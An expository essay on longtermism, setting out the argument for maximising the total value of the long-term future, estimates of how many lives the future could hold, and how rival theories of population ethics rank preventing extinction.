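# Maximising the total value of the long-term future: the argument, its assumptions and the few who could act on it

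## The goal of maximising total value and the argument for it

Maximising the total value of the long-term future, as a goal in ethics, means bringing about the largest sum of value across all the lives that will ever exist, however distant in time or space. Some philosophers think anyone with this goal would attend mostly to effects more than a century away, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. Some also think a small number of people and institutions are unusually well placed to produce such effects. The debate belongs to moral philosophy and decision theory, and the view discussed in most of the recent literature is called *longtermism*.

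An agent with this goal ranks its options by how much value each would add to the whole of history and picks the one that adds most. A donor can choose where to give this way, a graduate can choose a career, and a finance ministry can set a budget. Any mind, human or not, could hold the goal if it can foresee consequences and choose between plans. It could do so without thinking about the goal constantly. In his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) draws a comparison with a financial trader, who may earn more by following simple rules than by working out the expected return on every transaction.

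The goal of maximising total value favours the distant future only when combined with further claims about how large that future is and what anyone can do to affect it. A maximiser who knew that the world would end next year would spend everything on people alive today.

### Three terms

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which. Suppose one world has ten people, each with a life worth 5 units of welfare, and another has twenty people, each with a life worth 3. An axiology that adds up welfare ranks the larger world higher, 60 to 50, while one that averages welfare ranks the smaller world higher, 5 to 3. Under either axiology, it is a further question whether anyone is required to bring about the better outcome. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) illustrates this with a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond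 and fetch her football. If her joy would outweigh the annoyance of ruined clothes, wading in has the best consequences, but one might still think that the passer-by is free to refuse.

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. This figure lets us rank the ticket against other uses of the money, even though the ticket will never pay £3. By the same calculation, a 1% chance of saving 300 people counts for as much as saving three people for certain.

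An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. This sense of the term goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) and Bostrom's earlier work. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a brutal worldwide tyranny that lasted as long as civilisation does, even if the population stayed large. A plague that killed half of humanity but left the rest able to rebuild would not count.

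Existential catastrophes matter so much in this argument because, as Beckstead points out, an existential risk of x% reduces the expected value of the future by x%. Suppose the future is worth V if it goes well and nothing after a catastrophe. A 10% risk then leaves an expected value of 0.90V. Cutting the risk to 9% raises the expected value to 0.91V, a gain of one hundredth of V.

### Longtermism, weak and strong

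The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017 for the view that effects on the very long-run future chiefly determine the value of our actions. He later reconsidered, and the word on its own now stands for a milder claim. In *‘Longtermism’*, MacAskill (2019) guessed that most people would find the milder claim attractive, and observed that environmentalists and feminists had not needed to call their cause the most important thing in the world. Under the definitions he settled on in 2021, longtermism counts improving the long-term future as *one* of today's key moral priorities, while strong longtermism counts it as *the* key priority.

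Strong longtermism has an axiological form, about which options are best, and a deontic form, about what people ought to do. Someone can accept the axiological form and reject the deontic one, just as they can agree that fetching a football from the water would be best without thinking that anyone ought to fetch it.

Stating the axiological form exactly turned out to be hard. Perhaps, as MacAskill's post concedes, most of the value of our actions comes from their long-run effects while most of the *differences* in value between them come from short-run effects. If every option had the same enormous long-run payoff, the far future would hold nearly all the value and be useless for choosing. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, deal with this in two clauses, which they apply to the most important decisions facing agents today:

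- (i) An option cannot be near-best overall unless it is also near-best for the far future.
- (ii) An option that is near-best overall does many times more good in the far future than in the near future.

The far future here begins roughly a hundred years from now. Benefits are improvements over wasting the money or time in question. All the values are *ex ante*, meaning they depend on the information available at the moment of choice, not on how things turn out. If clause (i) is true, a chooser can shortlist options by looking only at their far-future effects. The deontic form is the parallel claim about duty, that in those same decisions one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

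The claim has narrowed. The first version of *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2019) applied it to "a wide class of decision situations". The 2021 version applies it only to the most important ones, such as a society or an individual spending money that isn't restricted to a particular cause, or an individual choosing a career.

Even supporters of the view have not settled how far it reaches beyond such cases. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) argue that the standard argument supports only a minimal version, on which certain key decision-makers should direct significantly more resources towards existential risks from technology. This version could be true even if the best opportunities ran out once such work absorbed 2% of world GDP. On the expansive version, far-future effects determine the ranking of options in nearly every choice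 that nearly everyone makes, and would probably continue to do so for decades even if more than half of world GDP went to the cause. Greaves and Tarsney think the expansive version may be true but find the arguments for it much more speculative. They seem right that the two are often conflated, and refuting the expansive version does not refute the minimal one.

### The benefit ratio

Greaves and MacAskill derive their two clauses from a simpler condition, the benefit ratio. It holds when the greatest far-future benefit available without net harm to the near future is many times the greatest near-future benefit available. The proof is short and can be followed using small numbers.

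Suppose the greatest near-future benefit on offer is 1 unit, and some option brings 10 units to the far future while doing no net harm in the near future. The best option overall must then be worth at least 10 units. An option is near-best if it achieves at least 90% of the best option's value, which here means at least 9 units. At most 1 of those 9 can come from the near future, so at least 8 must come from the far future. That gives clause (ii), with a factor of eight. It is also 80% of the 10 far-future units on offer, which gives clause (i).

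Clause (i) can fail when an option helps the far future but harms the near future. Suppose another option would bring 100 units to the far future but do 95 units of harm now. It is worth only 5 overall, so nobody should pick it, but it raises the far-future maximum to 100, and the 10-unit option is no longer near-best for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill therefore prove clause (i) only after excluding every option that does net harm in the near future. They call this restriction innocuous, and it probably is for their argument. But an agent whose goal is to maximise the total has no such reason to exclude these options. If the harm were 50 units instead of 95, the option would be worth 50 overall, and a maximiser would choose it.

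To estimate the ratio, they use insecticide-treated bednets as a rough upper limit on near-future benefits. Nets in malarial regions save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The question is then whether $100 can do many times more good than that for people who will live after the next century.

### The argument in six premises

The case for adopting the goal, and for expecting a few agents to act on it, has six premises, since the benefit ratio alone is not enough. The sections that test these premises are named in italics.

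1. **The future is vast in expectation.** The probability-weighted number of lives still to come is enormous. *How many lives the future could hold.*
2. **Value adds up across lives and times.** Each life makes its own contribution to the total, whenever it happens and however many others there are. *How value is added up across lives and across time*; *When the total is infinite.*
3. **Some acts have lasting effects.** Something that agents can do now would change the value of the far future, in a direction they can foresee. *Whether an action now can change the far future*; *Not knowing which actions help*; *Preventing catastrophe or improving the future that survives.*
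4. **Expected value is the right way to rank options.** This holds even where the chance of success is minute. *Tiny chances of enormous value.*
5. **Some agents can perform such acts.** *Which people and which times have most influence*; *How likely anyone is to be among the influential few.*
6. **What is best is what one ought to do.** *Whether anyone is obliged to maximise*; *What happens when a few act on the goal.*

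The conclusion is that those agents ought to do whatever most increases expected total value, and that this will be an action aimed mainly at the far future.

Beckstead separates the additive premise into several ideas. *Additionality* holds that a period of history with good lives in it is better than a period in which nothing of value happens. *Period Independence* holds that the amount a period adds to the value of history as a whole does not depend on what happens in other periods. *Temporal Impartiality* holds that this amount does not depend on when the period comes. He then adds *Risk Neutrality*, his name for the premise about expected value. If all four hold, a future that is about equally good throughout has a value roughly proportional to its length. He offers this as an approximation for realistic cases and does not claim to have solved population ethics, the study of how to compare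 outcomes in which different people exist.

Strong longtermism can rest on weaker assumptions than the goal of maximising total value. Greaves and MacAskill first assume a total utilitarian axiology for simplicity, then relax it. If the absence of future people is no loss, for instance, preventing extinction matters much less, but it can still matter a great deal how well things go for a large population that will exist anyway. They cannot easily give up a zero rate of pure time preference, because their argument fails if a benefit counts for even modestly less each year merely because it comes later. Someone whose stated goal is to maximise the total has less room to relax the assumptions, since that goal cannot be justified without the additive premise.

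Greaves and MacAskill think their case is weakest in three places: the numbers for how much good a given sum can do for the far future, cluelessness (having no adequate basis for judging whether long-run effects are good or bad overall), and the worry that ranking by expected value is "fanatical" when probabilities are tiny. All three bear on the premises about lasting effects and expected value, and Greaves and MacAskill do not list the size of the future among them.

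### Where the argument came from

The impartial standpoint is much older than longtermism. In the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) argues that an egoist who calls his own happiness good "from the point of view of the Universe" must admit that it is no more important a part of that good than the equal happiness of anyone else. Sidgwick recognises that this argument will not move an egoist who claims only that his own happiness is *his* ultimate end. He also argues briefly that the date at which people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness, so a utilitarian should care about future people as much as about contemporaries, except that our effects on them are less certain. Much of the modern dispute is about how much this uncertainty matters.

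According to Beckstead's summary, Derek Parfit argued at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the worst thing about a nuclear war that killed everyone would be the loss of the trillions or more lives that might have followed, and of everything those people might have achieved.

Bostrom turned the idea into a maximising rule. He argues that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly, even though every second of delay forgoes a huge number of possible lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or avoid would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of that length. For a utilitarian, he concludes, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" The conclusion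 requires that at least a large part of the good adds up across people and does not shrink much with time, but it does not require a utilitarian view of what makes a life good.

In his dissertation, Beckstead widened the focus from catastrophe to the whole trajectory of civilisation. A slight but permanent improvement in moral values, for example, might also raise the value of the entire future by some fraction. He did not claim great confidence in his thesis, and he asked only how good it would be to shape the far future, not whether we have a duty to do so. Greaves and MacAskill also addressed duty, and tried to show that their conclusion holds on a much wider range of moral theories. Their paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) for Oxford University Press, with contributions from critics as well as supporters.

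### Why a few agents might matter more than the rest

The idea that some minds matter unusually comes from another claim of Parfit's. He wrote in 1984 that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." He thought that science and technology were changing the world faster than ever, and that if humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe.

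In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) collects these passages and notes that Parfit asserts the claim in his books without arguing for it. The talk does contain one argument, that humanity will be less vulnerable once it has settled other planets, so the time before then is the dangerous one. MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that this is the most influential time ever.

Parfit's claim is about periods of history and doesn't establish which people can influence the long-term future. Billions of people may live in a decisive century with no means of affecting the outcome. Greaves and Tarsney name philanthropists, talented people choosing careers, and some policymakers as more likely to have such influence. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

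Greaves and MacAskill treat an individual donor as being in much the same position as a whole society, but on a smaller scale. On their estimate, $1 billion of well-aimed spending on the safety of artificial intelligence could lower existential risk by at least one in 100,000. A $10,000 donation with proportional effects would then lower it by one in ten billion. This gives little reason to single out an elite, since influence is proportional to the amount given and rich donors differ only in having more of it. A few people could still stand out because so few are trying to improve the long-term future. Greaves and colleagues argue that most people and institutions look only a few years ahead, so those who look further are likely to find good opportunities that nobody has taken.

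## How many lives the future could hold

The argument's first premise is that the expected number of future lives is vast. To estimate this number, we consider several ways history could go. For each one, we multiply the number of centuries civilisation lasts by the number of people who live in each century, then by the probability that history goes that way. The expected number of future lives is the sum of these products.

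In the simplest example, from Greaves and colleagues, humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving until Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would hold 10¹⁷ lives. A 0.1% chance of it adds 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) lives to the expected total, which is close to a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived.

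### How long, and how many at a time

Estimates of duration often start from the age of our species. *Homo sapiens* has survived for over 200,000 years, which would be surprising if nature were likely to wipe us out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore think the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year, according to Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?* A constant risk at that level would give humanity another 87,000 years on average. Other benchmarks are much longer:

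- A typical mammalian species lasts somewhere between half a million and ten million years.
- Mass extinctions happen once every 30 to 100 million years.
- Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and the Sun will go on shining much as it does now for about five billion.
- Stars will stop forming in about ten trillion years.

Newberry estimates that a humanity that never leaves Earth would last a million years. This ignores the risk that people destroy themselves, which is between 1% and 20% over the next century in most of the forecasts he collects. He replies that even a high risk could remove at most those million years, while learning to control such risks could add hundreds of millions. His reply holds if the risk is temporary, but if a 20% risk recurred every century, humanity would last only about five centuries on average.

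To estimate the number of lives per century, Newberry assumes that the population stays at the 11 billion that the United Nations projected for 2100. The United Nations (2024) has since lowered its projection to a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, which rounds to the same 10¹⁰. Earth might be able to feed far more. *Theoretical Limits to Growth* (2025) describes a 1967 calculation by de Wit, who assumed that crops could turn a quarter of incoming sunlight into food and estimated that Earth could feed about a trillion people. Allowing each person 1,500 square metres for non-farming uses cuts the figure to 79 billion.

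Newberry treats energy as the limit on population beyond Earth. The Sun produces about two billion times the power that reaches Earth, so he multiplies ten billion people by two billion to get a capacity of 2 × 10¹⁹ for the Solar System. He also considers digital persons, meaning minds that run on computers and matter morally as much as we do. If 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered such minds, and each used about as much energy as a human brain, Earth could support roughly 10¹⁴ of them.

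Greaves and MacAskill take six of Newberry's scenarios:

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for the lifespan of a mammalian species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

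The fifth row seems to contain a mistake. Newberry says he multiplies the capacity of the Solar System by the number of stars in the galaxy, but 10¹⁹ times 10¹¹ is 10³⁰, not 10²⁵. The other rows also suggest a mistake, since digital life raises capacity ten-thousandfold on Earth and in the Solar System but a billionfold in the Milky Way. With the correction, a galaxy of biological people would hold about 10⁴¹ lives over its history. The mistake understates the number of future lives, so it doesn't weaken the argument.

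Another slip inflates the expected number of future lives. Newberry describes a sceptical reader who gives the Solar System scenario one chance in 10,000, rules out anything bigger, and expects digital minds to get a trillionth of all resources. He says this reader should expect 10²⁸ future lives, but the inputs he lists give about 10²³, which is still a huge number.

### Why the largest scenarios dominate

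Expected value depends on the mean number of future lives, which can be far from the median. Suppose there is a 60% chance that humanity dies out almost at once and a 40% chance that another 100 trillion people live. The median number of future lives is then close to zero, but the mean is 40 trillion.

Greaves and MacAskill point out that optimistic possibilities can affect the expected number of future people much more than pessimistic ones. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone who expects ten billion people per century for a million years comes to give a 1% chance to a trillion people per century for 100 million years, their expected number goes up a hundredfold.

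Nearly all of the expected total therefore comes from the largest scenario that gets any real credence. A 0.01% credence in the Milky Way scenario without digital life adds 10³² lives, even on the printed figure of 10³⁶. How the remaining 99.99% is divided among the smaller futures hardly matters by comparison. Newberry's overall estimate of 10³⁰ is hard to reconcile with this, since even a one-in-a-trillion credence in a digital Milky Way would raise the total to 10³³.

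Greaves and MacAskill don't want their case to depend entirely on speculative scenarios, so they work with three estimates:

- **Main estimate, 10²⁴.** They think any reasonable estimate is at least this high, and probably much higher. A 0.1% credence in the Solar System scenario without digital life would be enough to reach it.
- **Low estimate, 10¹⁸.** This corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in that same scenario, and none at all in digital minds or in settlement beyond the Solar System.
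- **Restricted estimate, 10¹⁴.** Humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, with zero credence in anything larger.

The choice of estimate can change the practical conclusion. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that $100 spent on preparing for pandemics adds 200 million future lives on the main estimate, 200 on the low one and 0.02 on the restricted one. The same $100 saves 0.025 lives now if spent on bednets, slightly more than pandemic preparation adds on the restricted estimate. They still think their conclusion holds on that estimate, but only because of their figure for work on AI safety, which they concede no hard quantitative evidence supports. People who reject space settlement and digital minds have a much weaker reason to focus on the far future than they would on the larger estimates. Whether anyone should act on the tiny credences behind those estimates is a separate dispute.

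### Bostrom's calculation

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many lives we lose by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars. Drawing on earlier estimates, he supposed that computers built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

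Bostrom converts this to about 10²⁹ lives per second. A century has 3.2 billion seconds, so the exact figure is nearer 3 × 10²⁸, but he says it matters only that the numbers are huge. For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, he also supposes that ten billion biological humans could live around each star. He correctly calculates that the loss would then be more than ten trillion lives per second.

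In 2014 Bostrom estimated how many people could ever live. The version in *How big is the cosmic endowment* assumes that a tenth of stars have a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years. According to Newberry, the total comes to at least 10³⁵ lives, or 10⁵⁸ with digital minds. Both figures are estimates of what is possible, with no discount for the chance that it never happens.

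Bostrom's case for putting safety ahead of speed doesn't depend on the size of these numbers. Delay and catastrophe each remove a fraction of the same total, so the comparison between them is the same whether the supercluster has room for 10²³ people or 10³⁸.

This is the right comparison for someone who wants to maximise total value. Bostrom thinks someone who cares mainly about people already alive would have to balance speed against safety, if those people have some chance of living to see space settled. They may die of old age first if safety precautions delay settlement.

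### Falling birth rates

These estimates assume that the population will hold steady or grow to fill the space available. That depends on people having enough children to replace themselves, and two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries where they don't. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) calculate what would happen if the whole world settled at the American rate of 1.66 children per woman. A stable population needs about 2.05, so each generation would be roughly four-fifths the size of the last. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and fewer than 30 billion more ever would be, so about four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

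They compare this with a diagram in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, in which each stick figure stands for ten billion future people. A full diagram would need five million figures if ten billion people lived in each century for 500 million years, but only three at American birth rates.

Recent work mostly suggests that the decline will start sooner. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the world's population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), describes a model of 236 countries in which 219 have their own downward trend and none is levelling off. Projections for 2300 vary widely, though. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population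 hits its peak?* (2026) gives a central scenario of about 4.2 billion people, with alternatives from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

Geruso and Spears worry that a much smaller population would be easier to wipe out. They don't predict that the decline itself will continue until nobody is left. *Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023) casts doubt on projecting today's trend forward for centuries. One reason is that if some groups go on having well over two children per woman, and most of those children stay in the group, these groups will make up a growing share of the population until the average rises again. However, Geruso and Spears report that no low-fertility population has yet returned to, and sustained, a birth rate high enough to stop the decline.

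Low fertility may well be the most likely future, but it affects the median number of future lives much more than the mean. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of fertility staying below replacement until 2300. If humanity died out in all of those cases, the remaining 10% would still leave a tenth of the original estimate, or 10²³ lives instead of 10²⁴. Such a cut would matter more to the restricted estimate, under which pandemic preparedness is already slightly less cost-effective than bednets.

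### Doubts about space and digital minds

Greaves and MacAskill argue that there is no known scientific obstacle to space settlement or digital sentience, so it would be overconfident to rule them out. Newberry adds that the Voyager probes, launched in the 1970s, have already left the Solar System. But the Milky Way scenarios require far more than launching probes. Settlers would have to reach other stars, fill almost every system to capacity and keep going for trillions of years.

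The evidence for digital persons is even weaker. Newberry relies on surveys in which most machine-learning researchers expected machines to match human workers eventually. He admits that such a machine need not be a person in the moral sense, but says his scenario deserves some credence because nobody has shown it to be impossible. Forecasts of what machines will be able to do are little evidence of whether they will be conscious. Greaves and MacAskill make the better argument that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for consciousness in a computer. Someone who rejects those theories has no reason to count the digital rows of the table.

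However, ordinary doubt is not enough to reduce the estimate to the restricted one. If reaching the stars, filling the galaxy and lasting for trillions of years each had a 5% chance given the one before, the combined chance would still be about one in 8,000. The Solar System scenario would add fewer than 10¹⁴ lives only if we gave it less than one chance in ten trillion. It is hard to see what could justify that much confidence about the distant future, though it is also hard to see what evidence could distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in a billion.

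### Whether others would use the same resources

All these figures count the lives that would exist if humanity flourished. An agent who wants to maximise the total needs to know how much smaller it would be if humanity did not flourish, and that depends on whether other civilisations exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled part of it before we arrive.

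*Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources* estimates that other spacefaring civilisations would eventually take 64% of humanity's share of cosmic resources on conservative assumptions, and 84% on a best guess. The estimate draws on two earlier models of how often such civilisations arise and how fast they spread.

Both numbers depend on which decision theory one accepts, which is disputed. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about. Humanity has most to gain in a universe without rivals, so a causal theorist gives that case the most weight. According to the post, the claim that others would take most of our share is therefore mostly wrong under this theory, because in that case nobody else would be there to take it. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act is evidence for. In a large enough universe, that could include the choices of exact copies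 of oneself who live too far away to influence. Up to a point, such copies are more common where civilisations are more common, so universes with rivals get more weight.

If the 84% is right and the others would use the resources as well as we would, humanity's survival adds only 16% of the value it appears to. That divides the main estimate by about six, a small change compared with the gaps between the rows of the table. The discount could be larger, because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after our extinction, or smaller, because resources may decay before anyone else reaches them. If the others created nothing of value, the full amount would be lost with our extinction, and if they filled the galaxies with suffering, the loss would be even greater.

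## How value is added up across lives and across time

To turn a number of future lives into an amount of value, we need a theory of how lives combine. The simplest is the total view, on which the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here w₁ is the first person's lifetime welfare, w₂ is the second person's, and so on for all n people.

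The formula needs a zero point to determine whether an extra life makes the world better or worse. A life above zero adds to the total, and a life below zero subtracts from it. The formula also needs a common scale for comparing different people's welfare. Nobody knows how to measure either, so philosophers in this debate stipulate the numbers.

The formula also assumes separability. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define a separable theory as one on which we can ignore anyone whose existence and welfare are the same whichever option we choose. The lives of ancient Egyptians, for instance, would have no bearing on whether to prevent extinction today. Additive theories are separable, since they give each life a value that depends only on that person's own welfare and then sum these values. A trillion equally good lives therefore add exactly a hundred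 times as much value as ten billion. (Whether it is fair to trade off one person's welfare against another's at all is a separate moral dispute.)

### The repugnant conclusion

On the total view, however good the lives in a population are, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world has ten billion people with wonderful lives, each worth 100, for a total of 1 trillion. Another has two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each worth 1, for a total of 2 trillion. On the total view, the second world is better.

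This matters in practice to anyone who wants to maximise the total. If the resources for one excellent life could support several hundred barely good ones, a maximiser would choose the several hundred.

Critical-level theories avoid the repugnant conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare before adding up. If c is 2, the first world is worth 980 billion and the second is worth minus 2 trillion. But a third world, with ten billion people in agony at −100 each, is worth minus 1.02 trillion, so it ranks above the second, where two trillion people all have lives worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the strong sadistic conclusion. As Tarsney and Thomas point out, any additive theory that measures welfare with ordinary numbers implies one conclusion or the other. The repugnant conclusion seems easier to accept, because a life worth 1 is defined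 as good for the person living it.

### One choice under rival theories

Suppose a virus has made everyone infertile. Ten billion people are alive, each with a lifetime welfare of 1, and they will otherwise live out their lives normally. A government can afford one of two projects. The first raises everyone's welfare from 1 to 2. The second cures the infertility, after which 100 trillion more people will live, each with a welfare of 1.5. (The welfare levels come from an example in Tarsney and Thomas, and 100 trillion is the restricted estimate of future lives.)

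| Theory | Gain from improving present lives | Gain from preventing extinction | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | Prevention |
| Average | 1 | just under 0.5 | Improvement |
| Critical-level, c = 0.5 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | Prevention |
| Critical-level, c = 2 | 10¹⁰ | −5 × 10¹³ | Improvement |
| Prioritarian | 4 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | Prevention |
| Person-affecting | 10¹⁰ | 0 | Improvement |
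| Suffering-focused | 10⁹ | −10¹³ | Improvement |

On the average view, no number of extra people at 1.5 can raise the average above 1.5, while the first project raises it to 2.

The size of the future matters as much on critical-level theories as on the total view, but the critical level determines whether a larger future is better or worse. If the critical level c is 2, it would be better for humanity to die out, even though everyone who might have lived would have been glad to be alive.

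Prioritarian theories give more weight to a gain when it goes to someone worse off. In the table, the prioritarian value is the sum of the square roots of each person's welfare. Taking square roots hardly changes the comparison, because the theory is still additive and the new people still have good lives.

Suffering-focused theories put reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness. The table uses the strictest version, which counts only suffering. It assumes that each life contains 0.1 units of suffering, and that the first project would remove this suffering for people now alive. A milder version might count suffering ten times as heavily as happiness. A future life with 1.6 units of happiness and 0.1 of suffering would then be worth 0.6, and prevention would again be the better choice. The result changes only when suffering counts more than sixteen times as heavily as happiness.

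### Person-affecting views and the non-identity problem

Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. If people stopped having children, no one would be worse off for never having been born. In practice, extinction would probably kill everyone alive at the time. That would be terrible on these views too, but the loss would be about ten billion lives rather than 10²⁴.

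The simplest version of the view has trouble with choices that affect who is born. Suppose a country chooses between two energy policies, one of which would leave the air badly polluted in two centuries. The policies lead people to take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive at different moments, so by then they would have produced entirely different people. Those who live with the pollution can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Yet most of us think the polluting policy has a worse outcome. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

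On "narrow" person-affecting views, we can't rank the two outcomes, and Greaves and MacAskill reject these views for that reason. On "wide" views, we pair people in one outcome with people in the other and compare welfare within each pair. If ten billion people live at a welfare of 3 under one policy and a different ten billion live at 5 under the other, the first outcome is worse by 2 for every pair. In the infertility case, the 100 trillion possible people have nobody to pair with, so their absence still doesn't count as a loss.

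Wide views give weight to improving a future that will be populated anyway. Greaves and MacAskill use this to defend work on preventing an AI system from imposing a bad but lasting order on a large population. This reply is a good defence of longtermism but not of the goal of maximising total value, because wide views deny that a larger total is always better.

### Large background populations

Tarsney and Thomas show that the average view, which appears to conflict with the argument from the size of the future, can be compatible with it once we count the background population. This is their term for everyone whose existence and welfare our choice does not affect.

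The algebra is short. Suppose Z individuals exist whatever we do, with an average welfare of c, and we add n people with a welfare of w. The new average is (Zc + nw) / (Z + n), which exceeds the old one by

n(w − c) / (Z + n)

When Z is much larger than n, this fraction's denominator is close to Z whatever we do, so the gain is almost exactly proportional to n(w − c). This is the formula for a critical-level theory whose critical level is the background average.

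Suppose c is 1 and w is 3. With a background population of ten, adding 100 people raises the average by 1.82 and adding 200 raises it by 1.90, so the second hundred make little difference. With a background population of a million, adding 100 people raises the average by about 0.0002 and adding 200 by about 0.0004. In this case, doubling the number of people added doubles the gain, as it does on the total view.

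In the infertility case, the formula in their first theorem implies that the average view switches to favouring the cure once there are about 3.3 billion background lives with an average welfare of 0, or ten billion with an average of 1. Around 100 billion people have already lived. Even without counting animals, that is enough to make the average view favour the cure, unless those people's average welfare was above about 1.4.

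Most real choices involve small changes in the probability of extinction, for which the background has to be larger. Tarsney and Thomas consider a current generation of ten billion people with a welfare of 1, a 50% risk of extinction, and a potential future of 10¹⁷ people with a welfare of 2. They set the background average at 0 and calculate how much welfare the current generation should be willing to sacrifice to reduce the risk slightly. On their figures, a cut of one in 100 million would be worth the following sacrifice per person on the average view:

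- With no background population, 0.00000002 units.
- With a background of 10¹³, 0.00004 units.
- With a background of 10²⁰, 0.2 units, which is a fifth of each person's welfare and the same as on the critical-level theory.

With a background of 10¹³, reducing extinction risk matters thousands of times more than it would with no background, but an even larger future would add almost nothing to its importance. The future's importance keeps growing with its size only if the background is larger than the future.

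The larger backgrounds consist mostly of animals. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ wild mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth died each year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons lowers the mammal figure to about 10¹³. All these figures are far below the 10²⁴ lives in the main estimate of the future. A larger background would require life elsewhere in the universe, most of which lies beyond our reach. This is possible but speculative, so for the largest futures the result holds only if there are a great many aliens.

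Similar results hold for several other theories:

- On variable-value theories, extra lives add less and less as the population grows, up to a ceiling. (A ceiling on value also matters for gambles with tiny chances of success.) With a large background, these theories come to agree with a critical-level theory.
- Many egalitarian theories, which count inequality as bad in itself, come to agree with prioritarian ones.
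- One exception is geometric rank-discounting, which gives each person less weight than the person just below them in the ranking of welfare. With a large background, adding one excellent life can make the world so much worse, merely because many slightly better lives already exist, that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

The proofs cover only worlds with finitely many individuals, and the results about risk assume that we rank gambles by expected value.

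Defenders of the average view could reply that only individuals in our own future should count. Tarsney and Thomas answer with an example in which Alice and Bob each want the highest average welfare in their own future. Alice must create either one person with a welfare of 0, who will be gone before Bob makes his choice, or one with a welfare of −1, who will live after it. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that person and creates the one at 6, giving an average of 3 from Alice's standpoint. If she creates the person at −1, Bob creates the three at 5 to offset that person's low welfare, and the average is 3.5. Alice therefore creates the person at −1, though both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5.

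The average view's main attraction was that it avoided both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. Tarsney and Thomas show that it implies conclusions very similar to both once we add the new lives to a suitable background population, so it offers less of an escape from additive theories than it first seems to. But the average view may still count against a larger future. If the background consists of flourishing alien civilisations whose members live better than our descendants would, it implies that our survival makes the universe worse.

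### Whether the sum is positive

Estimates of the value of preventing extinction multiply the number of lives by their average welfare, which most authors assume is well above zero. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) finds this assumption, often unstated, in the work of Bostrom, Beckstead, Greaves and MacAskill.

Historical trends give some reason to expect improvement. People live longer than they used to, fewer children die of infectious disease, and more people have clean water and enough to eat. Peter Singer argues that moral concern has also widened, from the tribe to all of humanity. There is also some reason that doesn't depend on past trends: most people try to make their own lives go well, few try to cause suffering for its own sake, and better technology helps people get what they want. But this second reason applies only to those who have some say in how the future goes.

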